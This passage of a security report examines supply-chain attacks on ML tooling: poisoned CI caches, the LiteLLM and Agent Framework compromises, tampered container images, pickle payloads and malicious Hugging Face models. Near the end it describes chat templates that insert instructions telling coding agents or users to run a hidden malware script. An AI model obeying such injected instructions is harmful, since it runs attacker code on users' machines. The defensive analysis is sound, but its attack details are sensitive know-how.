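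The second pair of releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, so investigators could tell that the attacker had changed method. Attestations did not protect users at the time because pip did not check them when it installed a package.

The case also exposed a weakness in how projects adopt trusted publishing. Setting it up does not disable old API tokens, because some projects need both, for example when they also publish from a platform that PyPI does not support. PyPI opened an issue to address unused tokens in projects that use trusted publishing. It advised maintainers to revoke long-lived secrets, avoid `pull_request_target`, keep shared caches out of the release process, and scan workflows for such patterns with zizmor.

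### TanStack: the same route, without a stored token

Seventeen months later, an attacker used the same trigger and the same kind of cache to take over many more packages, this time from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two of each, within minutes. Few researchers use these libraries to train models, but AI companies build websites and internal tools with them, and the attack affected OpenAI.

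The attacker opened a pull request from a fork of the repository. A `pull_request_target` workflow ran code from the pull request, and that code placed poisoned files in the build cache. The project's release workflow restored those files when it later ran on the main branch.

At Ultralytics, the poisoned cache altered a package that the pipeline then published in its usual way. At TanStack, the malicious code published packages itself. There was no stored npm token to steal, but the release job had permission to request GitHub identity tokens, as trusted publishing requires. The malicious code read one of these tokens from the memory of the process running the job and used it to publish directly to npm.

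The resulting packages carried valid provenance attestations, which record where and how a file was built. TanStack's releases came from a job in TanStack's repository, so npm had no reason to reject them.

Trusted publishing worked as designed here. It protects a project from someone who copies a password or token and uses it elsewhere. But it gives publishing rights to a workflow, and any code running in a job with the right permission can use them. The barrier between outside proposals and the main branch's cache had failed again. A release job that used no shared cache would have closed this route. Publishing from a separate job that runs only the upload would also have helped, if something checked the files from the build job.

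The TanStack packages were part of a wider attack called Mini Shai-Hulud. In its notice about the attack, LiteLLM put the total at more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. One of the two was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the client library of the French AI company Mistral. The malicious code in that version ran when a program imported the library.

### LiteLLM 1.107.0: two stolen approvals

In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the LiteLLM library, and the company stopped releasing until it had rebuilt its process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* described a new pipeline with isolated environments, stricter checks and a separate release stage. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, reported that the company also moved releases to a dedicated repository. By October 2026, publishing normally required an authorised engineer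 to start the release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reconstructs the attack step by step, starting with an experimental system for running coding agents. On 27 May 2026, someone at the company committed a configuration file containing the system's master key to a public repository. Colleagues soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

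On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the agent system, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. The token came from GitHub's command-line tool and belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation rather than to a limited service account, so the attacker now had an owner's rights over every repository. GitHub issues such tokens after the user passes two-factor authentication, and does not require the second factor again when a program uses one for a sensitive action.

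The attacker then added workflows to branches of internal repositories to collect the secrets available to automated jobs. The workflows yielded similar command-line tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. Zanki (2026), working for the security company Socket, reports traces of this stage in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*. The attacker had access to LiteLLM's repositories for eleven days before publishing anything to its users.

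To publish, the attacker proposed a change that would make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to bypass and disable the rules, and pushed the change directly.

The last barrier was the approval from the office device, but LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement that same week to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. The rule was meant to ensure that two people agreed to each release, but GitHub could not check whether different people were using the two accounts.

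Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen by 13:23, but the malicious container images stayed up until 14:20. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malware collected credentials and, like the March version, ran whenever Python started.

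In its initial incident report, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later reconstruction suggests they were much less independent. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the approval rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the audit logs. Relaxing the rule therefore made the attack harder to notice, but keeping it might not have stopped the attack.

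The attack started because the key had not been revoked. A token that only allowed the agent system to open pull requests would have kept a break-in there from reaching the release process. A single owner's account could also switch off any protection on the release repository.

LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The attacker had changed what the pipeline built, so its signature could not reveal the problem. An attestation for such a release would identify the release repository and its workflow, but not automatically the second repository from which the workflow fetched the code. An investigator could follow the recorded revision to the altered workflow, but a user who checked only the publisher's name would notice nothing wrong.

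### Microsoft Agent Framework: two releases from outside the pipeline

The attack four weeks later on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, was technically much simpler, as far as anyone has established. The framework's main Python package, agent-framework, is a metapackage, which contains almost no code and mainly installs the framework's parts.

Version 1.26.1 of Microsoft's agent-framework, which had been compromised, appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that the security company's scanner flagged it 22 minutes later. PyPI quarantined it at 21:06, after about 31 minutes online, according to the times collected in Cornelißen's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026). The attacker uploaded version 1.26.2 about two minutes after the quarantine. SafeDep flagged it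 in four minutes, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:16, after about 8 minutes online.

As at Ultralytics, removing the first malicious release did not stop the attacker from publishing another. Quarantining a version stops people from installing it, but an attacker who still has publishing access can upload malware under the next version number. The second upload also improved the malware. Its file names were new, so a search for the names used in 1.26.1 would miss it, and it could steal identity tokens from GitHub Actions jobs as well as from Microsoft's Azure services.

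Both versions ran their code through a .pth file whenever Python started. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for Wiz, describes how the program detached itself from the process that started it, so that a test or build continued without delay. It used names that made it look like ordinary usage reporting. It collected environment variables, cloud credentials, saved passwords and Hugging Face tokens, then sent everything in one message to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect web requests.

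That choice limited the damage, because the attacker used a free address that accepts at most 100 requests. Read confirmed that it captured no more than 50. The malware sent one request each time it ran, so at most 50 machines or automated jobs lost credentials this way. The package normally gets about 192,000 downloads a month, which at a steady rate would mean around 170 in the 39 minutes when a malicious version was available. That estimate is compatible with 50 or fewer requests, since some of the downloads would have been of pinned older versions or by mirrors and scanners that never ran the code. Fifty is far fewer than LiteLLM's 49,000 downloads, but each request could contain working keys to a company's cloud. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes automated builds as the most exposed, because they often install everything afresh and run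 with powerful credentials.

The malicious releases differed visibly from genuine ones. Microsoft had always published a wheel with a source distribution, but the malicious versions were wheels only. The file grew from 6,681 to 10,402 bytes, a large change for a package with hardly any code. The GitHub repository had no tag for 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Read takes this as a sign that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI.

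SafeDep found a likely uploader, an account named vibiret that was created on the day of the attack and that PyPI listed as a second maintainer of the package. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, because PyPI does not publish which account uploaded a file. It is not known how the account got its publishing rights. It could also publish to five related projects, four of which install along with agent-framework, and it still had this access the day after the attack.

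The last point complicates the usual advice to return to the clean version. Version 1.26.0 pins the framework's core but accepts any release below 2.0 of those four other packages. If the account had published a malicious version of one of them, a fresh installation of 1.26.0 would have fetched it. None of the four had a new release by 18 November, and Taylor (2026) wrote a week later in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* that the framework's other Python packages were unaffected.

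Taylor, an architect at Microsoft, confirmed that someone had uploaded both versions without authorisation and that the malicious code was never in the repository. Microsoft nevertheless closed the repository as a precaution, without giving a cause. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that there was still no date for reopening it.

The management of publishing rights failed, whether through a stolen maintainer login, a token or some other route. A second control, provenance, was missing. SafeDep points out that PyPI had no attestation for 1.26.0 either, so users could not cryptographically tell Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's. Another Microsoft package, durabletask, had received malicious releases in May after someone stole its API token. Nobody has found a link between the two attacks, but Microsoft had recently seen what an attacker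 could do with a direct upload.

### What provenance can prove

The way attackers publish malicious releases has not followed a simple progression. The attackers who hijacked TanStack and LiteLLM put considerable effort into getting the real pipeline to publish for them. The attacker who hijacked Agent Framework apparently did not use the pipeline and still published two releases. Payloads have changed more consistently since 2024. The Ultralytics miner earned money from each infected machine and drew attention, while all the 2026 malware described here tried to steal credentials.

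An attestation can prove that a specific workflow, running from a specific revision of a repository, signed the file. A user who checks it knows that the file did not come from an unknown person's computer and that nobody altered it after signing. The attestation cannot prove that the build was clean, because a poisoned cache, malicious code in an earlier step, or a workflow that an intruder has redirected can all lead to a correctly signed malicious package.

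Attestations can mislead users in the worst cases, because users may take a valid signature as a sign of safety. The compromised TanStack packages had valid signatures. Attestations also make the pipeline a more attractive target, since an attacker who controls it can publish releases with the project's valid attestations. If installers started to require attestations, attackers who now upload directly would have more reason to break into pipelines.

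One reason to record where releases come from is that the records help investigators. At Ultralytics, maintainers could use them within days to see which releases had come from the pipeline and which had not, so they knew where to look. Microsoft's package had no such records, so outside analysts had to infer this from file sizes and missing tags.

Attestations could also stop some attacks if installers recorded which publisher to expect for each project. PyPI proposed this after the Ultralytics case, so that a release without the project's normal provenance would be noticeable at installation. Rejecting such releases would have blocked Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. It would have blocked the Agent Framework releases only if Microsoft had attested the earlier ones. It would not have stopped Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, any of the 84 TanStack versions, or probably LiteLLM 1.107.0, assuming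 that LiteLLM's pipeline normally attests its releases.

That is a modest record, but the uploads it catches are the easiest for an attacker to make, since they need only a token or a login. Attackers forced to go through the pipeline also leave more traces, though these help only if someone looks at them in time. At LiteLLM, secret-stealing workflows had been running for eleven days before the release, and nobody looked in time.

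Detecting a compromised build requires a different check, which is to rebuild the package from the source revision given in the attestation, on a clean machine without the shared cache, and compare the result with the published file. This would have exposed the miner in Ultralytics 8.3.41, and the user who compared PyPI with GitHub did a simple version of it by hand. For LiteLLM, the rebuild would have to start from the library's own repository, because repeating the altered workflow would reproduce the attack. The method is easiest for pure Python packages. Compiled packages, including many that run on GPUs, often differ slightly between builds even without tampering, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily indicate an attack.

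## Container images and prebuilt environments

A researcher can skip most of the installation by starting from a container image, a packaged file system with the software already in place. Docker and similar programs use the image to start an isolated environment called a container. Images are useful in deep learning mainly because the builder has already found a combination of CUDA, PyTorch and compiled extensions that works. But the researcher's own installer settings have no effect on this software. The builder chose the package indexes and versions, and the image contains whatever the installer fetched when the image was built.

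### What an image contains

The builder usually writes the image's recipe in a file named Dockerfile. The recipe starts from a base image, such as one from Nvidia that contains a Linux distribution and the CUDA libraries. Further commands install more software, and each command that changes files adds a layer. The image also includes a command that runs when someone starts the container. A server called a registry stores the finished image. Docker Hub is the main public registry, and GitHub runs another, GHCR.

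Anyone who uses a prebuilt image relies on the publisher of the base image, the author of the build recipe and the publishers of every package the recipe installed. If one of those packages contains a malicious .pth file, the malware runs when the container first starts Python, even if the user doesn't install or import anything.

Deleting a file in a later layer only hides it. If a recipe copies in an access token to download a private model and then deletes it, anyone with the image can still extract the token from the earlier layer. When Docker rebuilds an image, it reuses stored layers whose commands have not changed. The command `pip install litellm` does not change when PyPI removes a malicious release, so a rebuilt image can still contain that release unless the builder tells Docker to ignore its cache.

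In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, whether a container image was exposed depended on how it was built. LiteLLM reported that its official image was not affected because it pinned its dependencies and did not use the compromised PyPI packages. People who built their own image on the day of the attack with an unpinned `pip install litellm` could get the malware, and PyPI's quarantine had no effect on images they had already built.

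Pinning protected the official image only against the malicious packages. LiteLLM later explained that the credentials for publishing to PyPI, GHCR and Docker Hub were all static secrets in the same build environment. The attackers may therefore have been able to replace the image directly, but there is no sign that they did. LiteLLM compared its recent images with the source code and found them clean.

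### GPU templates, hosted notebooks and development containers

Many people use images without choosing one by name. GPU rental companies such as RunPod and Vast.ai offer templates that combine an image with a start-up command, network ports and environment variables. Other customers write some of these templates. A template often starts a notebook server or enables remote login, and users commonly add a Hugging Face or Weights & Biases key for their training script. Code in the image can read that key. On marketplaces where individuals rent out their own machines, the owner also controls the computer running the container, so a clean image does not protect the customer from a dishonest owner.

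Hosted notebooks such as Google Colab run on the provider's machines, in an environment the provider maintains. Malware in a notebook therefore doesn't reach the user's laptop, but it can reach whatever the user connects to the notebook. If the user mounts Google Drive, for example, any package the notebook loads can access the files there.

A development container is an environment that a code repository defines for its contributors. A file named devcontainer.json specifies the image and the setup commands. Most of these commands run inside the container, but the `initializeCommand` setting runs one on the host, which is the user's own computer if the container is local. The editor VS Code prompts the user to confirm that they trust the repository before it proceeds. VS Code can also share the user's Git credentials with the container and forward the SSH agent, a program that uses the user's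 keys to log in to other machines. Malware in the container could then use those keys during the session but not copy them.

### How one tag pointed to clean and malicious images

Users normally request an image by a tag, such as `latest` or `v1.107.0`. A tag is a label that points to an image, and several tags can point to the same one. Unless the registry locks a tag, anyone with publishing rights can move it to a different image.

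In March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to point the `latest` tag of Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, at malicious images. Because of the credentials, Docker Hub could not distinguish their uploads from the company's own. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) dates the first malicious image, tagged both `0.69.4` and `latest`, to 18:24 UTC on 19 March. Aqua Security recorded the attack as contained by about 20:38, but at 03:26 the next morning the attackers pointed `latest` at malicious content again. On 22 March they uploaded two more images, `0.69.5` and `0.69.6`, and moved `latest` once more. Aqua Security eventually restored the tag to the clean version, `0.69.3`.

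Someone who requested `aquasec/trivy:latest` could have received a clean image on 18 March, a credential stealer on 22 March and a clean image again on 24 March. Docker keeps a local copy of each image and normally reuses it, so restoring the tag on the registry did not remove the malware from machines that had already downloaded it.

A digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies an image by its content. It is written after an @ sign, either in place of the tag or following it. The digest covers the image's list of layers, which contains a hash for each layer, so changing any file in the image changes the digest. Docker checks the hashes on download, and if the registry no longer has that image, the download fails instead of returning another one. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) lists users who referred to Trivy images by digest as unaffected.

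That holds only for digests recorded before the attack. Someone who downloaded `latest` on 22 March and pinned its digest would have received the same credential stealer every time. A digest proves that the content has not changed, but it does not show who built the image or whether it was safe.

Backdoored images can remain available long after the backdoor is discovered. In March 2024 a developer found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, and distributions withdrew the affected versions. In August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in 35 images on Docker Hub, including official Debian images from the affected period. These images would have passed a digest check. Debian's maintainers kept them as historical records and advised people to use current ones. The practical danger was small because exploiting the backdoor required a running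 SSH server and the attacker's private key.

### The LiteLLM image of October 2026

Attackers who took over LiteLLM's release process in October published malicious container images along with the malicious Python package. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, the images appeared seven minutes after the package. The tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to malicious images on both Docker Hub and GHCR, so users who chose the stable tag also got the malware.

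LiteLLM's images stayed available after PyPI stopped serving the package, for about half an hour on GHCR and nearly an hour on Docker Hub. Jensen and Wang explain that LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. PyPI's quarantine does not cover images, so someone has to remove a malicious release from each registry separately.

Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* listed two protections that LiteLLM had introduced for its images after the March attack, signatures and Docker Hub release tags that nobody could change after publication. Locked tags prevent an attacker from replacing an older release under the same name. They did not help in October because version 1.107.0 was new, and tags like `latest` are meant to be reassigned to newer images.

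The malware also installed a backdoor. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that every hour a background process looked up a server's address in a file on GitHub, fetched more code from that server and ran it. GitHub no longer hosts the account that held the file, so the backdoor cannot find its server, but machines that ran it earlier may have received further malware. Restarting a container or clearing its temporary files can erase the traces, so their absence does not prove that the container was unaffected.

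Poisoned images can also spread malware to other images. Burckhardt (2026) notes that Docker Hub lists thousands of images related to Trivy, and any that were rebuilt automatically during the attack may have incorporated the malicious program. If so, their publishers would have distributed it under their own names. Organisations also keep copies of images on internal servers, where a malicious one can remain after the public registry deletes it.

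### How common are malware and leaked secrets in public images?

In 2022 the security company Sysdig examined more than 250,000 Linux images on Docker Hub and classed 1,652 of them, about 0.7%, as malicious. The largest group, 608 images, mined cryptocurrency. But the total also included 281 images with embedded secrets, which may just be the result of a careless builder. In 2024 JFrog, another security company, reported nearly three million malicious Docker Hub repositories. These held web pages that lured visitors to pirated content, malware or phishing sites. They contained no images, so the count is of little use for estimating the risk of running one.

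Leaked secrets seem to be much more common than deliberate malware. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns et al., 2023) found secrets in 8.5% of 337,171 images from Docker Hub and private registries, including 52,107 private keys. In late 2025 the security company Flare found that 10,456 of the images uploaded to Docker Hub in a single month exposed at least one secret. The exposed secrets included almost 4,000 keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. Flare's count gives no rate, but it shows that people who build images for AI work often make this mistake. Around three quarters of the developers who removed a leaked secret from an image did not revoke it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

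Old vulnerabilities are even more common. Kaur and colleagues (2021) scanned container images used to analyse brain data and found hundreds of known vulnerabilities in typical images. Updating the software removed roughly two thirds of them. Research images are likely to accumulate vulnerabilities because they are often meant to preserve the exact software behind a published result. Pinning an image by its digest has the same drawback, because the image gets no security fixes until someone changes the digest.

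None of these studies gives a separate rate for machine learning images. Vulnerability counts also often exaggerate the danger, because a flaw in a program that nobody runs is hard to exploit. A stolen key is usually a more immediate problem for a researcher working alone in a container.

### How well a container confines hostile code

A container is a group of processes on the host machine. Linux gives them their own view of files, processes and network connections, but they share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is generally harder to escape from.

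Hostile code often doesn't need to escape its container, because users give the container access to the host's files. People who run language models commonly mount the Hugging Face cache from their home directory to avoid downloading the same weights again. By default, that directory also contains the user's access token. Mounting only the subdirectory with the model files, as read-only, would keep the token out of the container.

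On shared clusters, researchers often use Apptainer, a container program that does not require administrator rights. It normally runs the container under the user's own account and mounts the home directory, so malicious code in an image can read the user's SSH keys and cloud credentials, just as it could outside the container. The mount also lets a malicious .pth file in Python's per-user directory run inside a clean image if the Python versions match. Apptainer can leave out the home directory, but the user has to request this.

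Some settings remove most of a container's isolation from the host. Programs control Docker on the host through the Docker socket. A container with access to this socket effectively has administrator rights on the host, because it can start another container that mounts the host's entire disk. Docker warned that several common ways of running Trivy mount the socket. Anyone who ran a poisoned Trivy image this way should treat the whole host as compromised. Privileged mode is similarly dangerous because it exposes the host's devices, including its disks, and lifts most of Linux's restrictions on the container.

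If a container runs as root, the administrator account, Docker normally lets it act as root on any host directory that the user mounts. LiteLLM's current image runs under an account with few rights, but LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* warns that older images can run as root.

Even a container without mounted directories usually has network access and the secrets it needs for its job. The October LiteLLM malware did not need to escape from the container to steal credentials. It searched the database of LiteLLM's proxy server, which stores an organisation's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers. On cloud machines, it also requested temporary credentials with the machine's own access rights from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that issues them to programs. Cornelißen recommends checking logs for such requests.

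Sharing a GPU adds another connection to the host. Nvidia's time-slicing lets several containers take turns on one GPU, but it provides no memory or fault isolation, so one container can use up the memory or crash another's job. Separate programs still have separate GPU address spaces, so one cannot simply read another's weights. Some data-centre GPUs can be divided into hardware partitions with their own memory. In both arrangements the containers share the host's driver, and a flaw in it could affect all of them.

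### Escapes through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

An image cannot include the part of the GPU driver that runs in the host's kernel, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects each container to the host's driver at startup by adding the GPU devices and the matching libraries. It has high privileges on the host while it handles files and settings from an image that a stranger may have written. Researchers at Wiz found two serious flaws in this step.

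The first, CVE-2024-0132, affected versions up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration. The toolkit checked a file before using it, and a malicious image could gain access to the host's file system by changing what the file referred to in between. Nvidia released a fix in version 1.16.2 in September 2024, but researchers found the fix was incomplete. Nvidia fixed the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4 in February 2025.

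CVE-2025-23266 affected Nvidia's container toolkit up to version 1.17.7, and Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. A privileged helper program on the host accepted environment variables from the image, and one of these could make it load a library from the image. The attacker's code then ran on the host with administrator rights. In versions before 1.17.5, the flaw applied only in one of the toolkit's operating modes.

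Both attacks required someone to start a container from a malicious image. That is a modest barrier on a researcher's workstation, but customers on a rented GPU server can start any image they like. A customer who escaped the container could reach the data and models of others on the same machine. The toolkit is installed on the host, so updating PyTorch or rebuilding the image does not fix it. On a rented machine, only the provider can update the toolkit.

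### Signatures, scanners and curated images

An image signature links a digest to a key or to a release workflow. Docker does not check signatures during an ordinary download, so users have to run a tool such as Cosign or make their cluster reject unsigned images. According to LiteLLM, AWS has no built-in check for Cosign signatures when it deploys an image, and Google's Binary Authorization cannot verify the newer kind that LiteLLM now uses.

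The Trivy attackers published images by two routes. They produced version 0.69.4 through the project's release pipeline, and GitHub lists a signature for that image. They uploaded 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Docker Hub with other stolen credentials, and GitHub lists no signature for either. A user who required a valid signature would therefore probably have rejected 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, but might well have accepted 0.69.4.

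LiteLLM's malicious October image had a genuine signature because it came from the company's own pipeline. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and now advises users to trust the old key only for images published before version 1.107.0. A user who still verified signatures against the old key, without checking when the image was published, could accept the malicious image.

Since 15 November 2026, LiteLLM has signed releases with short-lived Sigstore certificates, like those used for PyPI's attestations, instead of a stored key. An attacker can no longer steal a key and sign images elsewhere. However, an attacker who redirected the genuine workflow, as happened in October, would probably still get a valid signature.

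Vulnerability scanners list the software in an image and compare it with databases of known vulnerabilities. This can find an old copy of OpenSSL, but not newly written malware, which isn't in those databases. Docker points out that a vulnerability scanner would have had no basis for flagging the poisoned Trivy images. Some scanners also look for malware and secrets, but these checks also depend mainly on known patterns. Once investigators publish the digests of malicious images, searching an organisation's servers for those digests reliably finds exact copies, but not other images that incorporated the malware.

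A scanner needs access to the images it inspects and often runs in a build pipeline that holds publishing credentials, which made the Trivy scanner a valuable target. If the attackers came in through Trivy, the March attack on LiteLLM most likely started with a poisoned Trivy program or image, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Boost Security could not confirm which machine was involved.

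Curated images come from a company that selects, rebuilds and updates the software. Docker builds its hardened images from source code in a closed environment and reports that its Trivy image was not compromised. GitHub reports that Trivy programs people built from source were also safe, which supports this method. The attackers had added their code during the official build, not to the project's main branch. If they had added it to the source code, rebuilding would have reproduced it.

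Curation does not remove every known vulnerability either. In late 2026, Chainguard's page for its curated *litellm* image of the same proxy listed at least six high-severity vulnerabilities, four of them in OpenSSL. Some may be impossible to exploit in that image, and a curator will probably fix them sooner than a researcher with a two-year-old environment would. Curated images also rarely include a library released last week or a new paper's GPU code, which is a larger limitation for research. Researchers then run pip inside the container, and the new packages bring back the risks that the curator tried to remove.

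## Model and dataset repositories that run code

Trained models and datasets are dependencies too, and some run code when a program loads them. Most come from Hugging Face, where each has its own Git repository under a name such as `author/model`. A single line of Python, usually a call to the `from_pretrained` function, downloads the files and builds the model in memory. This doesn't use pip, so a lock file does not list the model and PyPI cannot quarantine it.

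A model repository can contain malicious code in the weights file, if the file's format allows it, or in Python files alongside the weights.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python (Kellas, Li et al., *PickleBall*, 2025). Some create simple values, such as numbers, while others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. An ordinary PyTorch checkpoint uses such calls to rebuild its tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights.

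Pickle does not restrict which functions a file can call, so an attacker can make a file call one that runs a shell command of their choice. Python runs the command while loading the file, before the researcher's program can inspect the result. The file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing. According to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), PyTorch's own file format, Joblib and Dill all build on pickle and have the same weakness.

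### Safetensors and the weights-only loader

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with a table of each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file holds the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function chosen by the file's author. It also rejects the file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the space after the table. Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that this prevents an attacker from appending a hidden program.

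PyTorch's developers kept pickle but restricted it. Their weights-only loader permits only a short list of functions, mostly those needed to rebuild tensors. It has been the default since version 2.6, which also fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code despite the restriction. The loader also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files had a model the loader would refuse. The developers of Flair, a library for analysing text, turned the protection off so that their models would load.

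In March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle file, according to Kellas and colleagues. Many also offered the same weights in safetensors format, but more than 4,500 had only pickle. Leading open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, already came as safetensors, though people who adapted them sometimes added a pickle file of their training settings, which isn't needed to run the model.

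### What trust_remote_code permits

Weights in a safe format still need code that applies them. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading language models, includes this code for common designs. Developers of a new design often put their own Python files in the model's repository, and the configuration file lists the classes that Transformers should load from them. Transformers is meant to run these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has all the user's permissions, like an installed package. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found that many developers who discussed the setting thought it only allowed the library to load metadata.

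Siddiq and colleagues also found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. They identified these repositories by a tag or by typical file names, so some may load without the custom code. The share is small, but it includes new designs, which researchers are most likely to want to try. The number of such repositories created each month rose from a few dozen in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

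Leaving `trust_remote_code` off has not always stopped a model repository from running code. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers. An attacker could put a payload in a model's configuration file, and an ordinary `from_pretrained` call would run it even with `trust_remote_code=False`, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The next month, Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Anyone who relies on the setting therefore also has to keep both libraries up to date.

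Datasets could also include loading scripts. Hugging Face's Datasets library first required users to opt in to running them, then dropped support for them in version 4.0 in 2025.

### What scanners find and miss

Hugging Face scans every upload with a general antivirus program, the pickle file scanner Picklescan, and tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. None of the five model-sharing platforms that Siddiq and colleagues compared offered a full sandbox for custom loading code.

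Large totals from scanners are a poor measure of the amount of malware. Protect AI scanned more than four million models and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026), but an issue can be an unusual function call in a harmless model. Siddiq and colleagues found matches for malware signatures in 7% of the repositories with custom code, but 83% of the matches were for an unrelated 3D graphics format.

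Düzgün's narrower search is easier to interpret. On 26 November 2026 he searched all 3.27 million public model repositories for malicious files in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. He found five, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker had appended a Windows program after the last tensor, where loaders do not read. Days later the attacker changed the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation for the model. The new template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program. Loading the file did not start the program, because the user still had to copy and run the command.

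The second attacker aimed at coding agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Safetensors models have the same kind of template in a separate file, so the format does not protect against this attack. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face has since disabled the five repositories, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models.

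Scanners also miss some malicious pickle files. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 malicious models. ModelScan missed nine, and a research tool missed 40. All but two of these models came from earlier scanning studies, so the miss rate for malware that nobody has found yet may well be higher. PyTorch's weights-only loader blocked all 84 but also blocked 95 of 252 harmless models. The team's own tool, which derives the permitted functions from each library's source code, blocked all 84 and 51 of the harmless ones.

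Most of the documented evasions exploit a difference between what the scanner reads and what Python runs. Picklescan looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and ReversingLabs reports that researchers at the company Checkmarx found others that run code but were not on the list. In early 2025, ReversingLabs found malicious models with broken pickle data. Picklescan could not scan these files properly, but Python executes pickle instructions in order, so the payload ran before Python reached the fault. Hugging Face then updated Picklescan to handle such files.

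Another model used an old TAR-based container that PyTorch could still open but the scanners could not. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 reports that Hugging Face showed the model's scans as "No issue" or "Queued". Current versions of PyTorch do not load this container unless the user turns off the weights-only loader. Researchers are still finding ways around the scanners, including methods described in *ShadowPickle* (2026).

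### Imitated releases

In May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because users ran the script themselves, the attack needed neither pickle nor `trust_remote_code`.

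The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes these numbers as "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people ran the script, though it helped the repository trend, which probably brought in real users.

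A campaign that began in September 2026 used custom loading code. Pluto Security found 31 repositories posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model, Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attacker targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If they allowed the custom code to run, it installed a cryptocurrency miner before any weights loaded, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The most popular repository, which contained no model, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it. Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

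### Abandoned account names

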